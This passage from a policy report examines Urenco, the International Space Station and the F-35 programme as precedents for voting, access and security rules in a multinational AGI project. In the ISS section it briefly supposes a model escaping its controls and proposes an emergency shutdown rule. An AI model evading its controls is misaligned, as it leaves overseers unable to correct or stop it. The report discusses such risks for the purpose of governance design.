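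The chip-supply countries would also lose an important source of leverage. Sales of chips between members would normally go ahead, but each transfer of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consensus. The Netherlands could not let ASML sell a machine to a South Korean factory unless both the United States and China agreed.

Scher and colleagues argue that the small Council reflects where power lies and keeps the treaty flexible. The Council could admit more countries, but each new member would bring another veto. If every member independently approved 90% of proposals, a council of two would pass 81% of them, a council of five 59% and a council of ten 35%. Members' views would be related, so the pass rate might fall less steeply, but it would still fall. The draft could give other states more influence without adding vetoes, for example by letting several of them jointly order an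 inspection.

They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest introducing it in stages. They expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, and would encourage them with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, or pressure them with sanctions.

The treaty might eventually lead to a joint project. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. They cite the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an early proposal from 2023 for an exclusive international project, as a way to avoid a race. But they reject building AGI for now, even jointly, because nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values. If that changed, other countries would have to negotiate their votes in the new project with two states that could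 each keep the ban in place.

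## Urenco: three governments keep a short list and a company runs the plants

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and West Germany created its legal basis in the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970. A committee of the three governments decides a short list of questions, mainly about who may have the technology, and the company decides almost everything else. Urenco's most valuable asset is secret knowledge that could help a country build a bomb, and in this respect it is closer to an AGI project than Intelsat was.

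Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. A long series of centrifuges can raise the share of uranium-235 to the few per cent that most power stations need, or to the 90% or so that bomb-makers want. A customer who buys reactor fuel can't enrich it to that level, but someone with the centrifuge design can try. The design is therefore roughly comparable to a model's weights, and the fuel to the model's answers.

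### Three near equals

All three countries had made progress on centrifuges before they began working together, and the treaty gave each the right to an equal stake. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments still own a third each, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, share the remaining third.

Urenco is only partly comparable to an AGI project. None of its three governments had to give up a large lead, so giving each of them a veto was a fair exchange. In an AGI project, the United States would give up much more. Unanimity is also easier among three members than it would be among the nine founders in MacAskill's plan.

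### What the Joint Committee decides

The governments supervise Urenco through a Joint Committee, in which each has one vote and every decision must be unanimous. The treaty, as printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives the Committee ten tasks:

| Subject | The Committee's task |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Decide questions about the checks against use in weapons |
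| Secrecy | Decide questions about classification and security procedures |
| Transfers abroad | Decide on sending information, licences, equipment or materials outside the three countries |
| Ownership | Approve the joint companies' founding documents and owners, and any changes |
| Sites | Approve the location of major installations |
| Research | Approve programmes that the governments fund jointly |
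| Royalties | Arrange payment for inventions that each country contributed |
| Upheavals | Decide or recommend a response to developments that could seriously affect the business |
| New partners | Advise the governments on terms for working with other countries |
| Interpretation | Settle questions about the treaty that the companies raise |

The Committee can issue directives on any of these subjects, and the companies must carry them out. Prices, staffing and the running of the plants are not on the list. Urenco says the Committee has no role in day-to-day operations, although Urenco's executives meet the Committee periodically.

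The governments also had to approve any clause with major financial implications in the companies' main contracts until the companies had built their first 350 tonnes of annual enrichment capacity. Intelsat's fallback rule, by contrast, gave partners the least power in the early phases. Urenco's approach would suit an AGI project whose first contracts determine who builds the models and where.

If the governments disagree about an export, it does not go ahead. The treaty has no general fallback rule, but it sets a deadline for research. A government that wants to start a new commercial centrifuge programme must first offer it to the joint company. If the company has not accepted within four months, the government can proceed alone, although it must offer the results and wait up to another four months before using them. Partners therefore get the first chance to take part, but they can't stop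 the research by delaying their answer.

Urenco must also use its best endeavours to meet orders from customers in the three countries, even if it needs to build more capacity. If money is short, the customer's government or local companies can cover the shortfall, and Urenco must then fill the order. A similar clause in an AGI project could let a partner secure computing time for its own users by paying for extra chips.

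RWE and E.ON want to sell their third of Urenco, and the German government plans to buy it for about €4 billion, according to Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, which cites the German newspaper Handelsblatt. The British government reportedly asked Germany to buy the shares to keep Urenco under European control, after interest from the United States. The Joint Committee must agree unanimously to any sale of shares, as Carnegie Endowment (2013) explained during an earlier attempt to sell. Bostrom's plan for open investment in AGI companies gives foreign governments no comparable protection.

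### Two vetoes over Brazil

In June 1975, West Germany agreed to build eight nuclear power stations in Brazil and supply the technology to make their fuel. *From Bonn with love*, a history of the agreement, reports that both countries would have preferred Urenco's centrifuges, but the Dutch and British vetoed the export. The veto did not stop West Germany from exporting its own experimental enrichment method, the jet nozzle, instead. A partner's veto over an AGI project's models would likewise not cover a model that another member had built separately.

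The second dispute was over fuel. Urenco had a contract to supply two of the reactors from 1981, until Brazil could enrich its own uranium. Reactors produce plutonium, which a country can extract from the used fuel and put in a bomb, and Brazil had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil accepted a compromise in January 1978, according to *Brazil uranium supplies* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. It would store any extracted plutonium under rules set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the IAEA had not set such rules in time, Brazil and the three governments would agree on rules themselves.

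The Dutch government had wanted stricter terms but went along with its partners, and its parliament then rejected the compromise. According to the CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily Tuesday 7, February 1978* (1978), the parliament wanted firmer storage terms by 1981, before the first delivery, rather than in 1985, when extraction was due. It also wanted any new Urenco customer to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities.

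The treaty required a unanimous vote to export enriched uranium, so the Dutch should have been able to block the deal. But the CIA judged their leverage to be slight, because the British and West Germans were prepared to supply Brazil without them, even if this destroyed the consortium. Both worried that Dutch demands were damaging Urenco's reputation as a supplier, and both could have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch had refused to enlarge the plant at Almelo. The Dutch parliament approved the enlargement when it made its demands, so it conceded something its partners wanted before they had responded.

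Brazil's foreign minister reported growing West German irritation and signs that Bonn might not renew the Urenco agreement (Azeredo da Silveira, 1978, *Memorandum, Foreign Minister Azeredo da Silveira, Information for the President of Brazil*). From July 1981, any member could leave with a year's notice. Brazilian officials planned to use the uncertainty over Dutch supplies as an argument for buying a whole centrifuge plant from West Germany. If they had succeeded, Dutch caution about supplying fuel would have helped spread centrifuge technology, which is more dangerous than the fuel itself.

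The British did not share Dutch concerns. In March the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament there was "no need for a veto" because he considered the existing conditions adequate, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 20 March 1978 vol 946 cc415-6W* (1978).

The dispute ended in September, about seven months after the Dutch parliament's vote. The Dutch got a separate agreement with West Germany, published in Tractatenblad's *De levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978). West Germany promised to obtain Dutch consent before letting Brazil re-export uranium enriched in the Netherlands, or any nuclear material made from it. It also promised to share details of that material's physical security and to seek Dutch agreement to any changes. Brazil promised to start talks on a common position towards an international regime, according to FUNAG (1978), the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation.

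These seven months probably did not delay the power stations. Deliveries were not due until 1981, and in February 1978 builders were still working on the foundations of one reactor and the earthworks of the other. An AGI project could rarely wait that long to resolve a dispute over a release, so partners would do better to settle the conditions of access well before a model is ready.

The new Dutch rights over re-exports covered only uranium enriched in the Netherlands, which suggests that hosting a plant gave the Dutch some influence that their vote alone did not. In an AGI project, a partner with data centres on its territory might also be able to set conditions for their use, but its influence would shrink if the project could move the work elsewhere. Hansard's *HC Deb 13 February 1979 vol 962 cc477-8W* (1979) reports that the three governments had by then approved plans for a third plant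 at Gronau in West Germany, which would make West Germany less dependent on the Dutch plant at Almelo.

### Submarine fuel and a gap in the list

In June 2026 Urenco disclosed that the British government had asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The treaty forbids Urenco to make such uranium for bombs, but not for submarine reactors.

The Joint Committee may not be able to refuse the British request. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the treaty bars members from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, but a separate British military plant would not be commercial, and the Committee has no explicit power to deny a member centrifuges. The Dutch foreign minister went further, telling parliament in *Brief van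 de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026) that the United Kingdom had reserved the right to defence use when Urenco was founded and that the company was obliged to cooperate. The Panel could not tell whether anyone documented that reservation at the time.

A German opposition member of parliament argued that the unanimity rule amounts to a veto, according to taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer*. The Panel thinks company law gives the partners a better chance. The centrifuges come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco and the French company Orano own in equal shares. The Dutch, German or French side could instruct its representatives at ETC to oppose the supply. The Panel doubts that they will, and warns that the public might never learn of such a decision because it would count as an internal company matter.

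Equal votes therefore did not give the members equal rights. Britain could use the shared technology for defence because the treaty's restrictions on weapons fall mainly on the joint companies and on countries without nuclear weapons. An AGI treaty that restricted only the project's own models could have the same gap. The lead state might use the project's training methods to build a separate military model, and partners would have no vote on it. To prevent this, the list would have to cover what members do with shared technology on their own.

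### The Khan theft

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in Amsterdam in 1972 for FDO, an engineering firm subcontracted to the Dutch partner in Urenco. He visited the Almelo plant, and in 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating German reports on an advanced centrifuge. Through his job he saw designs from two of the three countries and the names of companies that supplied parts. His employer moved him away from centrifuge work in 1975 after suspicions arose, and he left for Pakistan that December. He went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, wrote in a report that Urenco's name will always be associated with that network.

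The treaty already required visitors from another member country to have security clearance at home, written accreditation and advance notice of the subjects they could see. But Khan was working for a contractor inside the Netherlands, so rules for official visitors did little to stop him. He was a danger because he had been given more access than his job should have required.

If a country lost a partner's secrets, it had to inform that partner without delay. But only the country where the leak happened could investigate and prosecute, so West Germany had to rely on the Dutch to pursue the theft of German designs. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

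### Using the centrifuges without the design

Urenco later let other countries benefit from its technology without joining the founders. The United States signed the Treaty of Washington in 1992, before Urenco built a plant there, and accepted the same conditions the founders had agreed at Almelo. It received some classified information about the plant, which the treaty was partly meant to allow. But the United States did not need to be able to make centrifuges to have a working plant.

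France joined through the Treaty of Cardiff in 2005, which allowed Orano to buy half of ETC. Orano's French plant uses ETC's centrifuges under what the industry calls a "black box" arrangement, in which the manufacturer supplies working machines but keeps the design knowledge to itself. Urenco and Orano share ETC as a supplier but compete with each other, so European competition authorities barred them from exchanging commercially sensitive information about their enrichment businesses through ETC.

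These arrangements suggest several levels of access for an AGI project:

| Level of access | Urenco example | Possible AGI equivalent | Position if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | Brazil's contract for enriched uranium | Answers from a model running abroad | Stored fuel lasts for a while, but access to a model can end at once |
| A plant at home | Urenco's plant in the United States | A model running in a partner's data centre, with its weights locked | Service may continue, but upgrades and repairs may not |
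| Part of the manufacturer | France's share of ETC, through Orano | A say in who receives models and on what terms | The partner can oppose the withdrawal from inside |
| The design | The founding countries | The weights and the training methods | The partner can continue alone if it has enough compute |

The second level might be enough for most partners' hospitals, tax offices and research, if they were also guaranteed continued service. The Treaty of Cardiff contains a supply guarantee, although the Panel says it would not cover a British military plant. In an AGI treaty, the guarantee would also have to bind the lead state's export authorities, since a government order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

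Black boxes are less secure for AI than for centrifuges. Using enriched uranium in a power station doesn't reveal how to enrich it, but a developer can copy some of a model's abilities by training a rival on its answers. Partners might therefore have to accept limits on collecting answers at scale, even if they never see the weights. Keeping weights secret on a machine in another country would also require technical safeguards that have not yet been shown to withstand a determined government.

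### Would a multinational project leak?

The Khan case supports the objection that a multinational AGI project would be hard to keep secret. Because the countries cooperated, German designs were at a Dutch site, where a contractor's employee could read them. Each additional laboratory, contractor and security service adds another place where someone could make a similar mistake. The damage could also come faster with AI. Pakistan needed years to turn stolen designs into a working enrichment plant, but a thief with a copy of the weights and enough chips could run the model almost immediately.

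Proponents such as MacAskill and Hadshar reply that members need not share all of the technology. A partner can vote on a release, use the finished model and receive incident reports without having the weights or the training code. Its experts could test the model on the project's computers and take away their findings but not a copy of the model. The protective filters could be off during these tests, as they were in the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra.

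This reply is a convincing reason to keep the weights in few hands, but only if the project enforces those limits every day. Khan's translation work shows how easily a practical need can override such limits. An AGI project would have similar needs: an engineer might have to repair a cluster quickly, or a contractor might ask for the full model to find a fault. The project could require two people from different member states to approve any access to the weights, and keep a record that all members can inspect. It could also improve on the Treaty of Almelo by letting members investigate a leak jointly, so that a country whose secrets were stolen would not have to wait for another country's police.

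## The International Space Station: consensus first, then the lead agency decides

On Urenco's Joint Committee, any one government can block a decision. The partners in the International Space Station (ISS) instead try to agree, and if they can't do so in time, the American space agency, NASA, usually decides. Each partner also controls the parts it built and has a fixed share of the station's use. This is closer to the bargain an American-led AGI project would need, because the United States was the station's largest contributor and did not want a committee to run a spacecraft.

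The station has five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, and eleven European countries that act as a single partner through the European Space Agency (ESA). In January 1998 they signed their treaty, the Intergovernmental Agreement, which replaced a 1988 version that did not include Russia. Crews have lived on the station continuously since November 2000, according to The Independent's *NASA will close the International Space Station after three decades*.

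### Who controls what

The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) prints the treaty in full. Article 7 makes NASA responsible for overall management, safety requirements and the coordination of operations. Under Article 5, each partner keeps legal control of its own modules and of its own nationals on board. Each partner also manages its own programme and can settle design questions that affect only its module, unless the joint technical documents already cover them.

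*A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* (Ferrazzani and Farand, 2014) reports that the United States had been ready to claim jurisdiction over the whole station. The Europeans had learned from Spacelab, a laboratory that ESA built for the Space Shuttle, that ESA lost control of costs and schedule when NASA could impose changes. Months of talks about the station produced the rule that each partner controls what it provides.

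NASA signed a separate memorandum with each of the other four agencies. These memoranda set up several levels of management:

| Level | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The Multilateral Coordination Board, with all five agencies and a NASA chair | Approves the yearly plan and settles disputes from the panels below |
| Long-range planning | One panel for operations and one for use, with a member from each agency | Draft the yearly plan by consensus |
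| Detailed planning | A NASA-led organisation with experts from the partners | Decides which cargo, crew and experiments go up, and when |
| Daily operations | Control centres in the United States and Moscow, with support from the partners' own centres | Run the station |

The panels are supposed to resolve most issues themselves, so few should reach the board. An AGI project could copy this with a standing panel of partner experts, which could settle most disputes over safety tests or access within days and escalate only those it could not resolve.

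### When the partners can't agree

Under Article 8.1.b of NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), the Multilateral Coordination Board should make all decisions by consensus. If it can't reach consensus on an issue "within the time required", the chair, who represents NASA, may decide. The article sets no fixed deadline, unlike Intelsat's 60-day fallback rule, so an urgent problem can reach the chair within hours and a minor one can wait.

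The same article bars the chair from deciding issues that are "not primarily technical or programmatic", including those with a political aspect. The agencies can only consult each other about these. The board also can't change rights that the memorandum specifically gives a partner, such as its share of use. But the article doesn't specify who decides whether an issue is political. In an AGI project, the lead state could call the release of a model technical while its partners called it political, so the treaty would have to list examples or name a referee.

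A partner that disagrees with the chair can take the dispute to senior officials and then to the heads of the two agencies. If the heads also fail to agree, the partner can use the treaty's dispute procedures. In the meantime, it does not have to carry out the decision on its own modules, although the decision applies to the rest of the station.

Design disputes follow a slightly different route. NASA chairs the board that controls the station's design, but ESA can appeal to a committee the two agencies co-chair. Until the committee rules, NASA may go ahead on NASA modules, and ESA may hold off on ESA modules. Japan has the same right under a memorandum published by its space agency, JAXA.

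In an emergency in orbit, the agencies follow procedures agreed in advance. If no procedure covers the problem, they consult each other, and NASA decides if they can't reach consensus or there is no time to consult. An AGI project could use a similar rule for a model that escapes its controls, allowing the lead state to shut it down at once.

The right to hold off works because the station consists of separate modules, so the right would transfer only partly to AI. A partner with a data centre could refuse to run a disputed training job on its own machines, though the lead state could probably run it elsewhere. The right would not help once the lead state had published a model's weights.

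### How often NASA overruled its partners

NASA seems to have used this power very rarely, but the evidence comes from insiders and does not include a count. Cline, Finarelli and two colleagues, who had all worked on the programme, wrote in about 2002 that there had "hardly been any instances" of a unilateral NASA decision (*Structuring Future International Cooperation*, 2015). Lyn Wigbels, who negotiated for NASA, told ASK Magazine (2013) that the partners had almost always reached consensus. Ferrazzani and Farand, who worked for ESA, remember orderly decisions "without a trace of dispute".

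The last claim goes too far, because the partners had argued publicly in 2001 about a paying visitor. That April, Russia used a spare seat on a Soyuz spacecraft to take an American private citizen to the station. Russia could press its case because it had its own way of getting there. The partners agreed on draft conditions for this first case and published general rules in January 2002. The crew panel that wrote the rules decides only by consensus, and its chair rotates among the agencies.

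If NASA rarely overruled its partners, that may also be because they gave way early. A partner has less reason to hold out if it knows NASA can make the final decision. Ferrazzani and Farand point out that the United States' lead role lets NASA impose technical specifications on its partners, along with the costs of meeting them. Partners could therefore lose a lot of money without NASA ever invoking the chair's rule.

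The arrangement has at least survived serious political conflict. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five agencies, including Russia's Roscosmos, took part in a board meeting, according to NASA's *Multilateral Coordination Board Joint Statement*.

### Military use, module by module

All the partners promised to use the station for "peaceful purposes" but disagreed about what this meant. The US Defense Department wanted to carry out national security work in American modules without foreign approval. Canada, Europe and Japan wanted no military-sponsored work. According to Cline and colleagues, the American negotiators knew their side would not change its position, even if every foreign partner left the programme.

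The partners therefore let each partner decide what counts as peaceful use of the modules it provides, and confirmed this in side letters. Europe can refuse an American military experiment in the European laboratory but can't stop it in an American one. No partner may use this right to cut another off from power or other shared resources.

This is the best evidence so far of how the United States might respond if partners asked for a vote on military uses of AGI. Officials were prepared to lose the partnership over a civilian laboratory with modest military value, so they would probably be at least as firm about AGI. Partners might still get a veto over military work in data centres on their territory, though the lead state could move the work.

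### Fixed shares of power, space and crew time

Russia keeps everything its own modules produce, as the memorandum between NASA and RSA (1998), the Russian Space Agency, confirms. The other four agencies share the rest of the station. They first set aside what is needed to keep it running, which the memoranda call housekeeping, and then divide the remainder by fixed percentages:

| Agency | Share of power and crew time | Share of laboratory space |
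|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | 97.7% of its own, and 46.7% of both the European and the Japanese laboratory |
| Japan | 12.8% | 51% of its own |
| ESA | 8.3% | 51% of its own |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese laboratories |

ESA and Japan gave up almost half of their own laboratories in exchange for American and Canadian services such as power and robotic arms. The same percentages apply to crew places. In a planned crew of seven, Russia would have three places and the other partners would share four. ESA's 8.3% share of those four is a third of a place, or one astronaut in every third crew. Canada would get one in about every eleventh crew.

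Each of the four also owes a matching percentage of the shared running costs, so Japan owes 12.8%. Governments dislike sending money abroad, so the agencies mostly pay each other in goods and services. For example, NASA agreed to launch the European laboratory, Columbus, on the Shuttle, and in return ESA paid European companies to build two connecting modules for NASA. The agencies only had to agree that the exchange was fair, and did not try to match it dollar for dollar.

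Partners can also barter or sell parts of their shares to each other. All the partners must consent before anyone from a non-partner country can use the station. Otherwise, a partner's plans get automatic approval if they stay within its share and don't conflict with anyone else's.

### Would a share of compute protect a partner better than a vote?

The four agencies' percentages are shares of use, not votes, so Canada can use its 2.3% without finding allies, and NASA can't outvote it. If the percentages were votes, NASA's 76.6% would win every two-thirds decision, and the other three agencies would have no influence.

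An AGI project could divide its compute in the same way. Suppose it has 1,000,000 chips and needs 400,000 for training, safety tests and its own operations. Members share the other 600,000, and partner P has a 10% share, so it gets 60,000 chips for its hospitals, companies and researchers. In general, a partner with share *s* gets *s*(*T* − *H*) chips, where *T* is the total and *H* is what the project keeps for its own work. The lead state may control both *T* and *H*:

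| What happens | Chips for members | P's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| The project's own work grows to 700,000 chips | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| The lead state cancels a data centre with 300,000 chips | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| The lead state adds 1,000,000 chips outside the agreement | 600,000 | 60,000, now 3% of all chips instead of 6% |

P's percentage never changes, but P can still lose half its chips or half its weight in the project. The loss of weight follows the station's own rules, because the memorandum gives partners no rights in later additions. This matters more for an AI project, which might multiply its chips within a few years, than for a station, which grows slowly.

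Partners could protect themselves by capping the project's own use at 40% of all chips and applying the shares to new chips too. In the last case, P would then get 120,000 chips. Partners might also want a guaranteed minimum number of chips in case the total shrinks. Changes to these terms should need partners' consent. A short list of reserved decisions could therefore protect the shares without requiring members to vote on each use.

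Trading would make the shares more flexible. If P needed only 40,000 chips one year, it could lend the other 20,000 to another partner in exchange for engineers or electricity. It could also cover its part of the running costs by hosting chips or testing models.

A well-drafted share therefore protects a small partner's access better than a small vote does. But chips are of limited use without the right to run the project's latest models on them, and a share gives the partner no control over what the lead state does with the rest of the chips. P could have all 60,000 of its chips and still be unable to stop the release of a dangerous model.

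### When the lead state changed the plan

President Reagan announced the station in 1984 and wanted it within a decade. In 1993, American budget cuts threatened the project and Congress nearly cancelled it. The United States redesigned the station and proposed bringing in Russia, partly to save money. Canada, Europe and Japan had committed to a different station, but Russia could not become a full partner without their agreement, because the 1988 treaty had no procedure for admitting new members.

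The original partners accepted Russia and used the occasion to ask for changes of their own. Negotiators had planned to make only the essential amendments, but they needed fifteen rounds of talks, from April 1994 to December 1996, and ended up replacing the treaty. The talks do not seem to have delayed the work much, since the original partners kept building their modules. Legal formalities didn't delay it either, because most of the governments promised to follow the new treaty as far as their own laws allowed until it took effect. For Europe, that was not until 2007.

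The partners had less influence over a later American cut. By about 2002, the United States had decided on its own to reduce the station's capabilities to save money, and the other partners called the result unacceptable. The cut postponed a crew rescue vehicle. Under the NASA and ESA memorandum, the station would have a crew of seven only once NASA had supplied this vehicle and a living module. Europe, Japan and Canada would keep their percentages, but a smaller crew would have less time left after maintenance for them to share. Cline and colleagues thought a crew of six had become more likely. NASA could ask Russia for the extra Soyuz spacecraft needed for this, but it would have to offer compensation, and the partners had not agreed how to divide the six places.

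The memorandum gave Europe, Japan and Canada little protection against US budget cuts. Each agency's duties depend on the money its government provides, and an agency with funding problems only has to warn and consult the others. Partners could protest, appeal to the heads of the agencies or slow down their own work, but they had already spent years building modules for this particular station. AGI partners would face the same risk if the US Congress could cut the project's budget every year. They could ask for several years of funding in advance, or for their own payments to fall automatically if the lead state delivered less than it had promised.

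The lead state can also delay its partners by accident. After the Shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, all the partners had delays and extra costs for almost three years. ESA had hoped to launch its Columbus laboratory in 2002, but it went up in early 2008.

### Russia and the retirement date

Russia has more power than the other partners because the station depends on it. At first NASA did not want any foreign part to be essential to completing the station. It made an exception for Canada's robotic arm and then relied on Russia for basic functions, including engines that keep the station in orbit. Cline and colleagues think this reliance helped Russia "drive a hard bargain".

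The argument over when to retire the station is a recent example. The other partners had agreed to operate it until 2030, but as of May 2026 the Russian government had approved its part only until 2028, according to TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030*. Russia accepted 2030 in July, after talks with the United States (The Moscow Times, *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030*, 2026). NASA and Congress already wanted to continue until at least 2032, according to Turner's *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (2026). In October a Russian deputy prime minister said that Russia was discussing that date with its partners (Sputnik, *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题*, 2026).

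Mutual dependence also causes problems. In June 2026, while NASA and Roscosmos disagreed about how to patch an air leak, NASA told its astronauts to prepare for a possible evacuation. NASA is responsible for the safety of the whole station, but each partner maintains its own modules, so a decision by NASA alone may not get a repair done.

Europe, Japan and Canada have less leverage over the stations that will replace the ISS. NASA is paying companies to develop private stations and plans to buy services from them. The partners' rights to use the ISS come from the equipment they provided for it, so they will have to negotiate or pay for a place on the new stations. In an AGI project, shares tied to particular data centres would lose their value much sooner, because chips become outdated within a few years.

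## The F-35 programme: what a paid share is worth against the lead state

Partners in the International Space Station kept legal control of the modules they built, but partners in the F-35 programme have less control because the United States is the first owner of every finished aircraft. The F-35, which began as the Joint Strike Fighter (JSF), is a stealth fighter designed by the American company Lockheed Martin. Eight other countries paid to help develop and produce it. They got seats on a board, contracts for their companies and places in the queue for aircraft, but none of these kept Turkey in the programme when the United States decided to remove it in 2019.

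### Three tiers and one steering board

Countries joined the development phase in three tiers, depending on how much they paid. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* lists the members of each tier, and a board document from November 2008 gives the number of aircraft they planned to buy:

| Development tier | Members and planned purchases |
|---|---|
| 1 | United States 2,443, United Kingdom 138 |
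| 2 | Italy 131, Netherlands 85 |
| 3 | Australia 100, Turkey 100, Canada 80, Denmark 48, Norway 48 |

The tiers mattered less in the production phase, which began with a new memorandum of understanding in 2006. Taylor (2019), in *The F-35 Dispute and Tensions in the U.S.-Turkey Relationship*, describes Turkey as an equal member for production, although it had been in the lowest tier for development. Each country had one representative on the JSF Executive Steering Board.

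Under the programme's contracting rules, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts*, partners with larger shares of the development costs still had priority when the programme could not fill every order, unless the board decided otherwise. Turkey planned to buy more aircraft than the Netherlands but would normally have come behind it. All partners came before outside buyers.

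Paying into the F-35 programme did not guarantee work for a partner country's factories. Other joint weapons programmes awarded contracts based on each country's contribution, but F-35 partners' companies had to compete for them, according to a 2003 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO warned that support in partner countries could weaken if they were disappointed with the contracts they received. It also told Congress that the United States might have to pay almost all of any future cost increases, which gave Washington a reason to keep control of the spending.

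Membership also brought information. A Canadian official told parliament that Canada had received highly classified details of the aircraft through the memorandum before its air force had stated its requirements, according to openparliament.ca.

The US Defense Department does most of the buying, under American law. Partners send in their orders and can add national requirements if they pay for them. Before the department signs a contract on a partner's behalf, the partner must approve the amount it will owe within ten working days. If it misses the deadline, the department may treat it as having dropped out of that contract. A slow partner therefore risks its own order but doesn't hold up everyone else's. This rule would work well for buying chips for several members of an AGI project at once, but not for releasing a model, because a release affects every member, including those that haven't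 replied.

The JSF Executive Steering Board decided by consent in at least one case. Its *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008) moved some Dutch and American orders to different years. Neither country's total changed, nor did any other country's orders, but all nine members still recorded that they "mutually consent". The United States, with 77% of planned purchases, had one signature, as did Denmark, with 1.5%. All nine signed on the same day, so unanimity doesn't have to be slow when nobody objects.

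The memorandum left more contentious questions to national law. GAO reported in 2006 that the programme needed many export authorisations to share information, invite bids and carry out contracts. A partner that could vote on the delivery schedule might still have to wait for an American official's approval before its engineers could see a drawing.

### Britain's price for signing

In 2005 and 2006 Britain, the only top-tier foreign partner, threatened to leave the programme unless it could operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. It feared that the United States would withhold the stealth and electronics technology needed to maintain and modify the jets, according to Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006). The threat was well timed because Washington wanted Britain's signature on the production memorandum.

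In May 2006 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the F-35, and would keep "operational sovereignty" over it. Negotiators also planned annexes to the memorandum for individual countries. Britain signed on 12 December, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, U.K. sign next stage Joint Strike Fighter agreement*.

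Britain seems to have won a broad promise of "operational sovereignty" without full technical independence. The term could mean only that nobody else decides when British jets fly, or that British engineers can rewrite the software. In 2026 the United States still controlled software updates and the data packages that pilots need for missions, according to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*.

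Two other partners also threatened to leave over problems with the aircraft but stayed, according to Pentagon documents reported in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Insinna, 2019). Such threats carry most weight before a government commits to the next phase. Canada signed separate memoranda in 1997, 2002 and 2006, one for each phase of the programme. An AGI agreement could similarly require new signatures for each generation of models, so that partners could settle their terms before paying for the next one. But the lead state could also use a renewal to leave a partner out, as the United States eventually did to Turkey.

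### How the United States removed Turkey

Turkey agreed in 2017 to pay about $2.5 billion for the S-400, a Russian air defence system developed to find and destroy aircraft like the F-35. The Pentagon feared that if Turkey operated both, Russia could learn how the jet appears on radar. The White House said that the F-35 could not coexist with a Russian "intelligence collection platform", and that the United States had repeatedly offered Turkey its own Patriot missiles instead.

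Turkey disputed the danger and proposed a joint technical group to examine it, but the United States refused, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. The American concern may have been justified, but the United States both made the accusation and judged it, and the steering board had no procedure for testing the evidence.

In February 2019 Congress barred spending on F-35 deliveries to Turkey until it received a report on the S-400 purchase. The Pentagon suspended the delivery of two jets on 1 April. The first S-400 shipment reached Turkey on 12 July, and five days later the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme.

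The 2006 memorandum had no clause for expelling a member. Taylor, writing before Turkey's removal, found that it covered only voluntary withdrawal and termination by mutual agreement. But the United States could stop deliveries without such a clause, because the memorandum let each member halt transfers under its own national law. This right was most useful to the country that owned the finished jets. Turkey had formally received its first F-35 in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States for pilot training and never entered Turkish service.

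The formal removal took another 21 months. In April 2021 a Pentagon official told Turkey's state news agency that the United States had terminated the 2006 memorandum and signed a new one with the other partners, according to Duvar English's *US officially notifies Turkey of removal from F-35 program*. TRT World's *US formally removes Turkey from F-35 programme* (2021) lists all seven other partners as remaining members. Those partners could in principle have refused to sign, but their refusal would not have obliged the United States to deliver jets to Turkey.

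Turkey had invested about $1.4 billion, according to Suciu, in *Τουρκία*, and had planned to buy 100 aircraft. Six jets that Lockheed Martin built for Turkey are still in storage in the United States. Turkey also stood to lose $9 billion in future parts sales, according to a Pentagon official whom Courthouse News quoted in 2019.

Turkish companies made more than 800 parts for the aircraft, which gave Turkey some leverage. Taylor cites an estimate that removing Turkey would delay 50 to 75 aircraft by 18 to 24 months. Washington removed Turkey anyway, but kept buying from it for a time. Proto Thema (2021) reports that the Pentagon said it would continue to depend on Turkish contractors for key components. The chip-supply countries in an AGI project would be harder to replace than Turkey was, but they should not assume that being a supplier would protect their membership.

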